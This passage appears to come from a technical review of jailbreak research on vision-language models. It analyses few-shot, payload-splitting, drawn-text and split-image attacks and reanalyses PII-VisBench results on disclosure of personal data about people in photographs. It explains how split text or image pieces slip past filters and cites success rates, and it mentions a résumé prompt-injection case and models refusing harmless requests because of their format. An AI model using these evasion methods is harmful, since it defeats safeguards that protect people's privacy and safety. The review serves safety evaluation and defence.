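Adding five examples to the prompt helped the attacker most on models that already leaked data without them. The percentages for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests 35 questions per condition. If so, the attack with examples succeeded one fewer time on GPT-4o and four more times on Claude 3.5. Claude 3.5's reported refusal rate under the same attack is 97%, so some answers must have counted as both refusals and successes.

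Using up to 50 examples didn't significantly raise the success rate. This is consistent with the power law, because a strongly resistant model's probability of disclosure can grow many times over and still be too small to detect with 70 questions.

When the researchers used a computer search to improve the examples, the success rate rose to 97% on GPT-4o and 86% on Claude 3.5 without the privacy policy, and to 77% and 31% with it. The researchers had selected these prompts because they worked on open models, so these rates apply to a persistent attacker with computing resources, not to someone who types a few examples.

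In another experiment, the researchers asked four open models for email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a company's emails that the models had probably seen in training. Direct questions produced no correct addresses, but with five examples, the share of correct answers rose to between 9.5% and 47%, depending on the model. The models may not have memorised all of these addresses. Unlike a stranger's birthday, an email address can sometimes be inferred from examples that show how a company builds addresses from names.

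### Examples that include images

There is much less evidence about image-and-text examples in VLMs. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues tested seven VLMs, including two commercial models from 2026, on 13 categories of prohibited request. GPT-5 judged whether each answer broke the rules of its category. The table shows the success rates of attacks with altered images on five of the models.

| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 8 examples | 12 examples |
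| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 38% | 55% | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 26% | 49% | 58% | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23% | 46% | 52% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 34% | 44% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 39% | 47% | 56% |

Recent models are still sensitive to examples. The figures overstate the effect of ordinary examples because the researchers altered both the examples and the final request to make the attacks more effective. Even the column without examples therefore gives results for an attack rather than a plain question. Privacy violation was one of the 13 categories, but the published averages combine it with categories as different as malware and legal advice.

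The first four examples multiplied the odds of success on GPT-5.4 by 2.7, the next four by 1.6 and the last four by 1.4. This doesn't fit the simplest form of the evidence account, in which every example carries the same weight. The researchers allow for overlap between similar examples, and their other results support that. Attacks with eight examples from a single category succeeded 31% of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 46% when each example came from a different category. Safe examples also offset harmful ones. When six of the eight were safe, attacks succeeded 17% of the time, about as often as with no examples.

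On Qwen3-VL 8B, adding examples of refusals reduced the success rate of the eight-example attack from 58% to 43%. The researchers' own defence reduced it to 26% and lowered the average score on ordinary tasks only from 72.1 to 71.5. This defence uses a separate detector to decide when to add safe examples. It can also refuse outright when the detector's score is very high, so part of the improvement may come from filtering rather than from the examples.

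### From examples to a person in a photograph

Examples about unrelated harms may transfer poorly to a question about someone in a photograph. If examples of discrimination didn't carry over to deception, examples of dangerous instructions seem even less likely to carry over to "Where does she live?", because that question is harmlessly worded. Text-only examples also never demonstrate linking a face to a private fact. Varied examples might transfer better, but none of these studies tested that with photographs.

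Unrelated examples could make a model more cautious. In Wei and colleagues' small test of memorised personal data, few-shot JSON was less effective against GPT-4 than a plain question, perhaps because the harmful examples made the whole prompt look like misuse. The personas had also been less effective than a plain question.

A structured record with fields for a name, a birthday and a city has no place for a caveat. If every example is complete, a model that knows nothing about the person can continue the pattern only by inventing values. The email experiment may show this effect. When the base question contained no sample addresses, the full attack by Wang, Cao and colleagues scored 100% on approximate match, a loose measure, but 0% on correct addresses for all four models.

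To test whether the model invents personal data, an evaluator could mark some values in the examples as "unknown" and repeat the questions with computer-generated faces. If the model then leaves most of the fields blank, the completed examples probably led it to invent the data.

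## Payload splitting in text and across images

In payload splitting, the user divides a request into parts that look harmless separately and asks the model to join them before answering. In a harmless example, the user might send the strings "Why does br", "ead ri" and "se?" and ask the model to join them and answer the resulting question. A capable model would reply by explaining the role of yeast. If the developer of the model trained not to reveal how detective novels end adds a filter that blocks any message containing the word "murderer", a user can get past the filter by sending "mur" and "derer" as separate strings, and the model can still work out the question.

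*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a paper about a prompt-hacking competition, also calls payload splitting "token smuggling" and "fragmentation concatenation attack", and traces the second name to 2022.

### From computer security to chatbots

Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, borrowed payload splitting from attacks on ordinary software. Many security programs look for known patterns of malicious code, so attackers break the code into smaller payloads that don't match any pattern and reassemble it on the victim's machine. Kang and colleagues argued that chatbots had become vulnerable to the same technique because they had started to behave like programs. ChatGPT could store a piece of text under a name, join two pieces, follow steps in order and choose between steps according to a condition. Developers would not want to remove these abilities,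 because they are useful.

They tested 25 scenarios on OpenAI's models in early 2023, covering hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. An attempt succeeded if it passed the filters on prompts and answers and the reply wasn't useless. Thirteen scenarios, including all the scams, succeeded without any attack. Splitting got 11 of the other 12 through, which is the paper's 92%. Misspelling sensitive words and wrapping the request in a story each got all 12 through. OpenAI later patched many of the specific prompts, but modified versions still worked when the paper came out.

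These results are out of date, and they do not isolate the effect of splitting. The published examples also introduce an imaginary model with no content filter, which works much like a persona.

Wei and colleagues tested an automated version of payload splitting in 2023. GPT-4 picked out the words that marked a request as undesirable, and the researchers then split only those words. Most of the sentence stays readable, so the model has less to reassemble.

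### What an input filter can miss

A filter that checks each piece separately will not flag "mur" or "derer". A filter that checks the whole message can also miss the question if it searches for particular words or was trained on ordinary sentences, because the question is complete only after the model joins the pieces.

Kang and colleagues support this with a result from computer science: no general method can predict what every program will do without running it. If prompts are like programs, a filter can't always tell what a prompt will lead to without running the model. This shows that no filter can be perfect, but it is a weak argument about payload splitting in particular, because joining three strings is easy and a filter that joins them can read the question.

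Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, built a safeguard in which a model first rewrites the prompt and any images as one plain-English instruction, without answering it. The main model then receives this instruction, and if it refuses, the system refuses the original request too. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, this cut the success rate of two strong image attacks from 44% to 6%, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 13% to 17%. The rewriting model has to understand the input at least as well as the main model does, and a harmless request needs three model runs instead of one.

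The instruction to join the pieces can also reveal the attack. *SafeScientist* (2025), a paper on the safety of AI agents that do research, lists code that assembles text fragments as a warning sign. But programmers often join strings, so a filter that blocked every such request would block a lot of legitimate work. Checking the answer instead avoids this problem, since the answer is usually in plain language however the question was written. This check can fail too, as the 11 split prompts from 2023 also got past OpenAI's filter on answers.

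The pieces of a payload can also arrive in separate messages. Broomfield and colleagues sent text models the same harmful instructions in one message or over several, and asked for the answers in a cipher or a less common language. The average success rates were similar, at 21% for one message and 24% for several, but different attacks succeeded in each format. On Claude 3 Opus, 8% of the successful attacks worked only in one message and 42% worked only over several, so a test limited to single messages would have missed that 42%.

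An attacker can also scatter the pieces through documents that someone else gives to a model. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes résumés with fragments of an instruction in different sections. A screening model combines the fragments when it summarises the résumé. This is prompt injection rather than a jailbreak, since the attacker is not the user, but it poses the same difficulty for a filter.

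None of this explains why the model itself doesn't refuse once it has joined the pieces and has the whole question. The usual explanation is mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model learned to join text in pretraining but its safety training contained few split requests. Another possible reason, based on the first-tokens account, is that a model that begins by writing out the joined question is already complying at the point where it would normally refuse. These studies didn't test this.

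### Part of the request in a picture

With a VLM, an attacker can put part of the request in the text and the rest in an image. For example, a user might type "How do I make one of these?" next to a photograph of a paper boat. The text doesn't mention boats, so the request is complete only when the text and photograph are combined. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark, has one task that splits harmful instructions this way and another that renders the words as an image.

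FigStep, the best-known attack that uses text drawn in an image, puts the topic of a harmful request in the image and adds a neutral typed message asking the model to complete what the picture shows. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) tested it on six open VLMs with 500 questions and judged the answers by hand. The attack succeeded on 82.5% of the questions, compared with 44.8% when the same questions were simply typed. A question counted as a success if any of five attempts worked. The rate for typed questions was high partly because three of the ten topics were requests for expert advice, which some of the models readily gave.

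In a smaller test of 50 questions, Gong and colleagues compared typed words more directly with words shown in a picture. When they typed everything, including the words from the picture, the attack succeeded on 60% of questions with LLaVA 1.5 13B and 30% with a version of MiniGPT-4. With the words in the picture, the rates were 92% and 90%. The information was the same both times, so putting the words in the picture made the attack more effective on these models.

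One defence is to extract the text from each image and check whether it is harmful. When Gong and colleagues tested this, most of the failures occurred in the check. A text-recognition tool detected the words in 89% of their images, but Llama 2 classified only 40% of the extracted text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30%.

OpenAI used text recognition to protect GPT-4V, its first widely available VLM. In response, Gong and colleagues split the drawn phrase across three images, each with a meaningless fragment. On 50 questions, the attack's success rate rose from 34% to 70% on GPT-4V and from 48% to 62% on GPT-4o. The split version also used different typed instructions, which may explain part of the increase.

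Drawn words work less well on some later models. *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that FigStep succeeded 3% of the time on a late-2024 version of GPT-4o and 5% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but 33% on the open model Qwen2.5-VL 72B. The study used different requests, a stricter definition of success, and filters on both text and images, so the drop on GPT-4o can't be attributed to the model alone. The drop fits the finding by Li and colleagues that several VLMs now treat drawn words much like typed ones.

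Broomfield and colleagues tested models from 2024 on 500 harmful instructions, presenting each one as typed text, as one image and as several images while keeping its meaning the same. They counted an attack as successful if the answer scored above zero on Souly and colleagues' content-based scale.

| Model | Typed text | One image | Several images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
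| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

Splitting the words over several images made a large difference on the two Claude models and GPT-4o. It made almost no difference on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a single image worked far better on Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable to plain text. A developer who tested only one of these formats could get a badly misleading result.

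### One picture in several pieces

An attacker can also split a harmful image into pieces and leave the typed question unchanged. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four VLMs released in 2025, using pieces of equal size. The table shows the share of 1,000 attempts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged successful.

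| Model | Whole image | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 28.7% | 45.6% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 15.5% | 30.2% | 50.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17.8% | 41.8% | 62.9% | 4.3% |

Splitting the picture into three pieces worked best on every model. With four, the two open models often misinterpreted the picture and produced nonsense. Success also fell to nearly zero when the researchers shuffled the pieces, which suggests that the attack works only if the model can reconstruct the picture.

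The image encoder processes each piece separately, so the pieces first come together in the language model. Rashid and colleagues express the condition for a successful attack as

$$\max_i H(v_i) < \kappa \le H(v_1, \dots, v_k)$$

Here $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the pieces, $H$ is the amount of harmful content the model recovers from its input, and $\kappa$ is the level above which it reliably refuses a picture. The attack requires each piece to stay below $\kappa$ and all the pieces together to reach it. Cutting the picture into more pieces lowers the amount recovered both from each piece and from all of them together, so a fourth piece can make the attack fail by bringing the combined amount below $\kappa$.

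CS-DJ, which draws parts of a request among other pictures, did worse on all four models than splitting the request into three pieces. This is partly because many of its parts were openly harmful by themselves, and the models blocked them.

Llama 4 Scout could recognise harmful content in a split picture and still fail to refuse the request. To test whether a model might answer split requests because it can't tell what the picture shows, the researchers gave Llama 4 Scout 500 harmful examples, each in three equal pieces, and varied only whether the harmful content was in one, two or all three. The probability of refusal fell from about 83% when one piece held all the harmful content to 44% when it was spread across all three. When asked neutrally what the pieces showed together, the model answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

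The "probability of refusal" here compares how likely the model is to produce one fixed refusal and one fixed compliant answer, so it doesn't measure how often the model actually refused. The drop is still good evidence because the layout and the total amount of harmful content stayed the same.

Rashid and colleagues conclude that models learn to understand split pictures in ordinary training but learn to refuse only whole ones. Outsiders can't check this for GPT-5.2 or Gemini, whose training data are private, but the researchers could test it on an open model by adding split pictures to its safety training and seeing whether it refused them more often.

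They started from DPO, the method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For each training image they added cut-up versions and reused the same pair of answers, so nobody had to label anything new. The training loss, which the method tries to make as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} \log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta_k)\right]$$

Version $k = 0$ is the whole image, and the other versions are cut up. $\Delta_k$ measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the better answer than that of the worse one. The function $\sigma$ turns this into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. Because the loss averages over all the versions, the model can't reach a low loss by learning to refuse only the whole image.

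The researchers trained Llama 4 Scout on 1,000 examples, each in four versions. The attack success rate for payloads split into three pieces fell from 62.9% to 44.5%. The training generalized to three ways of splitting that it had not included, for which the success rate fell by about 15 percentage points. On harmless tasks with several images, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 76.8% and wrongful refusals rose from 0.8% to 1.4%.

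Training on split images helps, but a split image still succeeds more than twice as often as a whole one did before the training. Developers normally use at least ten times as many as the 1,000 examples used here, and a larger training set might do more. The comparison lacks a model trained on the same examples with whole images only, so some of the improvement could come from the extra safety training and not from the split images.

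Merging the pieces before the model sees them stops more attacks but also lowers accuracy on harmless tasks much more. When the researchers joined all submitted images into one and had a separate safety model screen the result, the attack's success rate fell to 17.2%. Accuracy on the harmless tasks fell to 33.1%, because many of them, such as spotting the difference between two pictures, require separate images. GPT-5.5, a newer model, has an input filter that rejects pictures that are simply cut up, but images with computed alterations still got past it.

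Harmful pictures can also be split up in training data. *VLMs can aggregate scattered training patches* describes models that learn from small patches of a picture, each paired with the same text description, and can later describe the whole picture. A developer who removes harmful pictures from the training data could miss patches that look harmless on their own.

### When the model can't join the parts

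A split request can fail because the model refuses or because it can't put the parts together. The table gives the four possible outcomes for a split question about the murderer in a novel.

| | The model refuses | The model doesn't refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **It joins the parts** | It understands the question and declines to name the murderer | It names the murderer, and the attack succeeds |
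| **It doesn't join the parts** | It declines because of one fragment or the strange format | It says something irrelevant, such as what the fragments might mean |

A judge that checks only for refusals counts both outcomes in the right-hand column as successes. A judge that checks only for harmful content groups the other three outcomes together, so a model that didn't understand the question looks as safe as one that refused it. The score Broomfield and colleagues used has this problem, since zero can mean either a refusal or a failure to decode the request.

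Suppose a tester sends the same 100 split questions to two models. The stronger model joins the parts correctly in 95 cases, then refuses 57 and answers 38. The weaker model joins them correctly in 20 cases, then refuses 2 and answers 18. It replies to the other 80 with nonsense. The weaker model's attack success rate is therefore 18%, compared with 38% for the stronger model, but it answers 90% of the questions it joins correctly, while the stronger model answers 40%. If a later version of the weaker model joins text more reliably but has the same safety training, its attack success rate could rise to about 90%.

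Published results suggest that some attacks fail because the model misunderstands the request. Gong and colleagues found that CogVLM, an open model from 2023, gave harmful answers to only 8% of plain typed questions, mostly because it misunderstood them. It often replied that the image didn't contain the information. When the words were in the image, it gave harmful answers to 87%. Broomfield and colleagues found that VLMs properly understood only 3% of instructions drawn in Welsh or Tamil, compared with 45% of those typed in the same languages. The low success rate of the drawn instructions is therefore weak evidence about the models' safety training.

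Qwen2.5-VL 72B was much more vulnerable to FigStep than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were, but less vulnerable to a new attack that required more difficult decoding. The new attack succeeded on 66% of requests with Qwen, 91% with GPT-4o and 95% with Gemini. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute Qwen's lower scores to insufficient decoding ability. Qwen's weakness against FigStep makes this explanation more plausible than better safety training.

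A refusal doesn't prove that the model understood the request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of the harmless instructions that Broomfield and colleagues presented in unusual image formats, probably because of the format in many cases. By splitting harmless questions in exactly the same way as harmful ones, a tester can check whether the model can join the parts and whether it refuses because of the format. If the model answers the harmless questions correctly, it can join the parts. If it refuses them, its refusals of harmful requests may have little to do with their content.

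### Why splitting hides little about a face

Payload splitting helps an attacker most when a request contains words or images that are alarming by themselves. A request for information about a person in a photograph often contains neither, because it is already split into an ordinary question and an ordinary portrait, which become sensitive only when combined.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies requests whose risk depends on the picture and the question together. In its opening example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the picture shows fresh food but unsafe if the food has spoiled, while asking for a description is harmless in both cases. A text-only filter will miss the unsafe request, and an image-only filter will also block the harmless description of the spoiled food.

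To test whether models represent the combination of image and text, the researchers built groups of four requests using scenes from MSSBench, an existing safety benchmark. Each group paired a safe scene and a hazardous scene with a request to describe and a request to act, and only one of the four combinations was unsafe. A method that used only the image or only the text could rank the unsafe request first in at most half of the groups. A linear classifier that used the internal vectors of Qwen3-VL 8B did so in 96% of them. The model therefore contains the information needed for a refusal, though the same kind of classifier did little better than chance when trained on one benchmark and tested on another.

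The study didn't look specifically at personal data, but some test sets may include such cases. According to *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the SIUO benchmark pairs text and images that are each safe alone but unsafe together, and privacy violation is one of its topics.

The attack in *PII-VisBench* splits only the typed text and leaves the portrait whole. If a model refuses because the user is asking for private facts about a pictured person, splitting the question should make little difference, since the model has both the question and the face once it joins the strings. The model could still refuse less often because the format is unusual.

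Splitting conceals more when the question names a kind of data that models often refuse to give, such as a social security number. Cutting the phrase "social security number" into fragments could get it past a filter that searches for it, but wouldn't give the model access to a stranger's number.

Cutting up the picture could also hide data printed in it. If a user cuts a photograph of a conference badge so that the name runs across two images, a filter that checks each image separately may miss the name, while the model can read both halves and join them. Cutting up a portrait might similarly stop a filter from detecting a face, but the model would have to recognise the person from the pieces. The split-image study didn't test either case, and its results with four pieces suggest that weaker models would often fail.

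## A test of seven attacks on questions about people in photographs

*PII-VisBench* tests directly whether the best-known text jailbreaks make a VLM disclose personal data about someone in a photograph. Shahariar and colleagues took seven attacks that Wei and colleagues had tried on chatbots in 2023 and applied them to questions about portraits. Their tables suggest that the attacks mostly didn't increase disclosure, but the tables contain apparent errors, and the researchers cut answers off so early that some attacks had little chance to work.

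### The faces and the questions

The benchmark has 200 faces, 50 at each of four levels of visibility. For the top two levels, the researchers ranked 100 people by the number of Google results for their names and split the list in half. The upper half consists of people known worldwide, and the lower half includes regional celebrities and academics. For the low-visibility level, they ran reverse image searches and kept real faces with few or no matches. The zero-visibility faces are computer-generated.

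The researchers asked each model the same 20 questions about each face, which makes 4,000 questions. Some ask for details that a photograph may show, such as eye colour and approximate age. Others ask for an address, a passport number, a medical condition or a mother's maiden name. No question includes the person's name, so a model can recall a fact about someone only if it recognises the face. The researchers gave the models no privacy rules because they wanted to see the models' default behaviour.

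The researchers tested 18 open VLMs with 0.3 billion to 32 billion parameters, released between October 2023 and October 2025. They ran every question three times and averaged the results. Averaging avoids the problem Nguyen and colleagues found with repeated attempts, where one odd answer in a hundred counts as a success.

### What the rates measure

Shahariar and colleagues report a refusal rate and a conditional disclosure rate, which is the share of non-refusing answers that contain personal data. Neither gives the chance that a question produces personal data. For that, one needs the overall disclosure rate, the share of all answers that contain personal data:

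$$o = (1-R)\,c + R\,d$$

Here $R$ is the refusal rate, $c$ is the conditional disclosure rate, and $d$ is the share of refusals that still contain personal data. The last term covers answers that copy out data and then add a warning, which the *VisualLeakBench* evaluator by Wang and colleagues would detect. *PII-VisBench* doesn't measure $d$, so calculating an overall rate from its tables requires setting $d$ to zero.

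Three judges decide what counts as a refusal: a search for stock phrases, GPT-4.1 mini, and Qwen3Guard 8B, a model built to classify unsafe text. Qwen3Guard alone decides what counts as a disclosure. Its category for personal data, as defined in Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), covers unauthorised disclosure of sensitive identifying information such as names, ID numbers, addresses, phone numbers, medical records and financial details. The list ends with "etc." and doesn't mention gender, age, race or eye colour. If a model says that someone has brown eyes, Qwen3Guard may therefore count the answer as neither a refusal nor a disclosure. A fifth of the questions ask for these four kinds of data, and models answer those questions more readily than almost any others.

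### Results without an attack

The table shows averages for all 18 models. The refusal rates are also averaged over the three judges. The last column gives the rate the paper labels conditional.

| Visibility | Refusal rate | Printed disclosure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 60.6% | 9.1% |
| Medium | 62.4% | 8.9% |
| Low | 69.0% | 5.3% |
| Zero (synthetic faces) | 66.4% | 6.5% |

Models refused less and disclosed more when the person was well known. Refusal rates for people of high and low visibility differed by eight percentage points, a statistically significant difference. Shahariar and colleagues suggest that models memorised facts about famous people in pretraining, and that this can outweigh safety training.

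Memorisation probably explains part of the gap, but it can't explain the difference between the two groups of unknown faces. Qwen3-VL 8B refused to name 62% of the low-visibility people, 8% of the synthetic faces and 10% of the most famous people. The model can't have recognised a person who doesn't exist, so something else about the pictures must have affected its refusals. Most of the famous faces came from a celebrity dataset and the low-visibility faces from two others, so visibility may be confounded with lighting, pose or picture quality. Testing several kinds of photograph of the same people would help to separate these effects.

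The averages also obscure large differences between models. Gemma 3 4B's disclosure rate was 21% for the most visible people and 5% for low-visibility people. LLaVA 1.5 7B's rate was about 26% at every level, including synthetic faces. LLaVA was probably making up most of its answers, since its rate was as high for people who don't exist as for celebrities.

The kind of data mattered more than the person's visibility. The next table gives average refusal rates for nine of the 20 questions.

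| Data requested | High | Medium | Low | Synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social security number | 88% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Phone number | 86% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Address | 75% | 74% | 85% | 85% |
| Date of birth | 59% | 62% | 79% | 69% |
| Name | 47% | 52% | 76% | 58% |
| Medical condition | 52% | 54% | 55% | 53% |
| Race | 36% | 38% | 44% | 41% |
| Eye colour | 33% | 35% | 20% | 21% |
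| Gender | 13% | 12% | 16% | 14% |

The models refused most often when the question named a number or a document. Shahariar and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training has taught models to recognise certain formats more than to understand privacy. The results for medical conditions support this view, because the models answered nearly half of those questions even though a guess about someone's health can do serious harm and a portrait is rarely a sound basis for one.

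Rewording the questions increased disclosure without any jailbreak. The researchers had GPT-5.1 paraphrase the questions, and the average disclosure rate rose from 7.4% to 10.5%. The largest change was on SmolVLM 2B, from 4.7% to 16.8%. It's less clear whether visibility still affected refusals after rewording. For two of the three judges, each model's published refusal rates are identical to two decimal places at all four levels of visibility. The most likely explanation is that someone copied a single average into four columns. Refusal rates from the third judge, Qwen3Guard, are higher at low visibility for most models.

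### What the printed disclosure rate is a share of

The no-attack disclosure rates are probably overall rates, although they are labeled as conditional. Each visibility level has 50 faces and 20 questions, so each run produces 1,000 answers. A percentage of 1,000 answers has at most one decimal place, so the average of three such percentages, rounded to two decimal places, always ends in 0, 3 or 7. All 72 printed rates fit this pattern. Conditional rates would have a different denominator for each model and level, so they could end in any digit.

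The results for Qwen2-VL 7B rule out the possibility that the researchers produced this pattern by rounding each run to one decimal place before averaging, because those results were identical in all three runs. For people of medium visibility, Qwen3Guard counted 339 refusals among the 1,000 answers, which leaves 661. The printed disclosure rate is 17.8%, or 178 of all 1,000 answers. No whole number of disclosures among the 661 gives that rate, since 117 would give 17.7% and 118 would give 17.9%.

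If this is right, the real conditional rates are much higher. Dividing by the share of answers that Qwen3Guard didn't count as refusals gives about 28% for the most visible people, 22% for low-visibility people and 24% for synthetic faces. Shahariar and colleagues report that models which don't refuse are "substantially less likely" to give out data about low-visibility people. By this calculation, about half of the drop from 9.1% to 5.3% would come from more frequent refusals, and the rest from what models say when they don't refuse.

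The correction also affects InternVL3 14B, the most cautious model in the study. It refused about 97% of questions according to Qwen3Guard, and its printed disclosure rate was 0.6%. That 0.6% of all answers is about a fifth of the few that weren't refusals, so the printed rate understates how often the model discloses personal data when it does answer.

### The attack results

The researchers ran the attacks on four of the 18 models. Two of the attacks, AIM and Evil Confidant, are personas. The table gives the refusal rate followed by the disclosure rate, as printed, for the original wording of the questions. The first row gives the averages over the four visibility levels without an attack.

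| Attack | InternVL3 14B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Gemma 3 4B | LLaVA 1.5 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96% / 0.6% | 71% / 5.2% | 41% / 14.7% | 40% / 17.2% |
| AIM | 95.4% / 0.2% | 45.9% / 5.3% | 60.5% / 8.9% | 48.5% / 8.0% |
| Evil Confidant | 99.6% / 0.1% | 80.2% / 1.0% | 64.0% / 12.2% | 59.7% / 9.8% |
| Few-shot JSON | 84.7% / 0.3% | 100.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% | 96.5% / 30.8% |
| Payload splitting | 59.9% / 0.5% | 11.7% / 2.3% | 47.3% / 0.0% | 9.9% / 3.9% |
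| Prefix injection | 99.9% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% | 96.0% / 0.2% |
| Refusal suppression | 82.7% / 1.0% | 50.4% / 1.1% | 46.7% / 9.6% | 50.1% / 16.4% |
| Style injection | 81.1% / 0.8% | 52.2% / 0.1% | 51.0% / 3.2% | 16.0% / 25.3% |
| Average of the seven | 86.2% / 0.4% | 62.9% / 1.4% | 67.1% / 4.8% | 53.8% / 13.5% |

The average disclosure rate was lower under attack than with plain questions for all four models. The average refusal rate rose under attack for Gemma 3 4B and LLaVA 1.5 13B, and fell for InternVL3 14B and Qwen3-VL 8B. Shahariar and colleagues say that the attacks expose "the fragility of open VLM privacy safeguards", but their attack table has no row for plain questions, and the comparison with plain questions makes that claim look much weaker.

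For some models, whether refusals rose or fell depends on the judge, and the attack table doesn't identify which judge was used for its refusal rates. If it was Qwen3Guard, the right baseline for LLaVA 1.5 13B is 54%, and the apparent rise of 14 points disappears. If it was GPT-4.1 mini, the baseline for Qwen3-VL 8B is 63%, and that model's apparent fall disappears instead. The changes for Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3 14B keep the same direction with any of the three judges.

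An average over seven attacks is also a poor guide to risk, since an attacker can pick the one that works best. Payload splitting reduced refusals from 71% to 12% on Qwen3-VL 8B and from 40% to 10% on LLaVA 1.5 13B, but on both models very few of the resulting answers contained personal data.

### Overall disclosure on LLaVA 1.5 13B

LLaVA 1.5 13B, a model from 2023, is the only one of the four with high disclosure rates under attack. Its highest conditional rate, 30.8%, came from few-shot JSON. But the model refused 96.5% of those questions according to the table, so the overall rate is only 3.5% × 30.8%, or about 1.1%. Style injection had a lower conditional rate and far fewer refusals, which gives 84% × 25.3%, or about 21%. (These figures multiply averages from the tables, so they are approximate.)

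The estimated effect of style injection depends on whether the printed rate of 17.2% without an attack is conditional or overall. If it is conditional, as labeled, the overall rate without an attack is about 8% using Qwen3Guard's refusal rate and about 10% using the average of the three judges, so style injection at least doubled disclosure. If 17.2% is already an overall rate, as seems likely from the arithmetic, style injection raised disclosure only from 17% to 21%.

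That smaller increase also disappears when the questions are paraphrased. The same calculation then gives an overall rate of about 12% for style injection, compared with a reported no-attack rate of 19%. So if the refusal column is correct and the no-attack rates are overall rates, no attack reliably increased disclosure on this model.

If the attack table's refusal column is correct, its disclosure rates can't be shares of all answers. Otherwise, with few-shot JSON, LLaVA 1.5 13B would have disclosed personal data in 30.8% of its answers while refusing 96.5% of the questions. The two tables therefore seem to use the same label for different quantities, so their disclosure columns can't be compared directly.

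The choice of no-attack rate matters for the other models too. Qwen3-VL 8B has an overall disclosure rate of about 2.9% under AIM. If its no-attack rate is 5.2%, the persona nearly halved disclosure, but if it is between 1.3% and 1.5%, the persona roughly doubled it.

### Refusal or compliance?

The paper's text contradicts its attack table. According to the text, prefix injection and few-shot JSON "consistently achieved the highest compliance", but in the table both have refusal rates near 100% on most models. The paper also describes payload splitting and style injection as less effective because they often had a lower refusal rate, which makes sense only if a low figure in that column means little compliance. Elsewhere, it interprets InternVL3's high figure as a high rate of refusal. The January 2026 preprint by Shahariar and colleagues has the same figures and sentences, so the contradiction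 didn't arise during publication.

The column may therefore contain some compliance rates (the share of questions the model did not refuse). The half of the table for paraphrased questions has at least one clear labelling error, because both columns for LLaVA 1.5 13B are labelled as disclosure.

The 100% refusal rates for prefix injection are hard to believe. They would mean that Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-VL 8B refused every question, including whether the person was a man or a woman, which they almost never refused without an attack. The few-shot JSON results for these two models have the same problem, although the examples in that attack involve dangerous requests and could have made the models more likely to refuse.

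But reversing the whole column creates new problems. InternVL3 14B, which refused 96% of plain questions, would have complied with 99.6% under Evil Confidant. LLaVA 1.5 13B would have refused 90% of split questions, although it refused only 40% of plain ones. The most plausible reading is that the rows for prefix injection and few-shot JSON show compliance and the other five show refusals. The table below gives the average refusal rate under attack for each reading.

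| Model | No attack | As printed | Two rows reversed | Whole column reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 67% | 39% | 33% |
| InternVL3 14B | 96% | 86% | 62% | 14% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 40% | 54% | 27% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 71% | 63% | 34% | 37% |

If two rows are reversed, the attacks reduced refusals on all four models, though hardly at all on Gemma 3 4B. That result would fit the earlier research on text models much better than the printed figures do.

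The overall disclosure rates for LLaVA 1.5 13B change as well. These are again approximate products of the printed figures.

| Attack | Column shows refusals | Column shows compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIM | 4% | 4% |
| Evil Confidant | 4% | 6% |
| Few-shot JSON | 1% | 30% |
| Payload splitting | 4% | 0.4% |
| Prefix injection | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Refusal suppression | 8% | 8% |
| Style injection | 21% | 4% |

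Out of 4,000 questions, the few-shot JSON attack produced personal data about 43 times if the column shows refusals and about 1,190 times if it shows compliance. If it shows compliance, the attack raised disclosure from 17% to 30% with the original questions and from 19% to 36% with the paraphrased ones, which would make it the only attack in the study that clearly worked.

Anyone with the stored answers could settle this by counting those that contain personal data and dividing by 4,000. The researchers have published their code, but they share the faces and answers only with qualified researchers who request them.

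### Answers of 20 tokens

The researchers limited every answer to 20 new tokens, or about 15 English words, which is enough to answer most plain questions. A sentence that repeats the question and ends in a date of birth just about fits, and one that ends in a social security number needs little more room.

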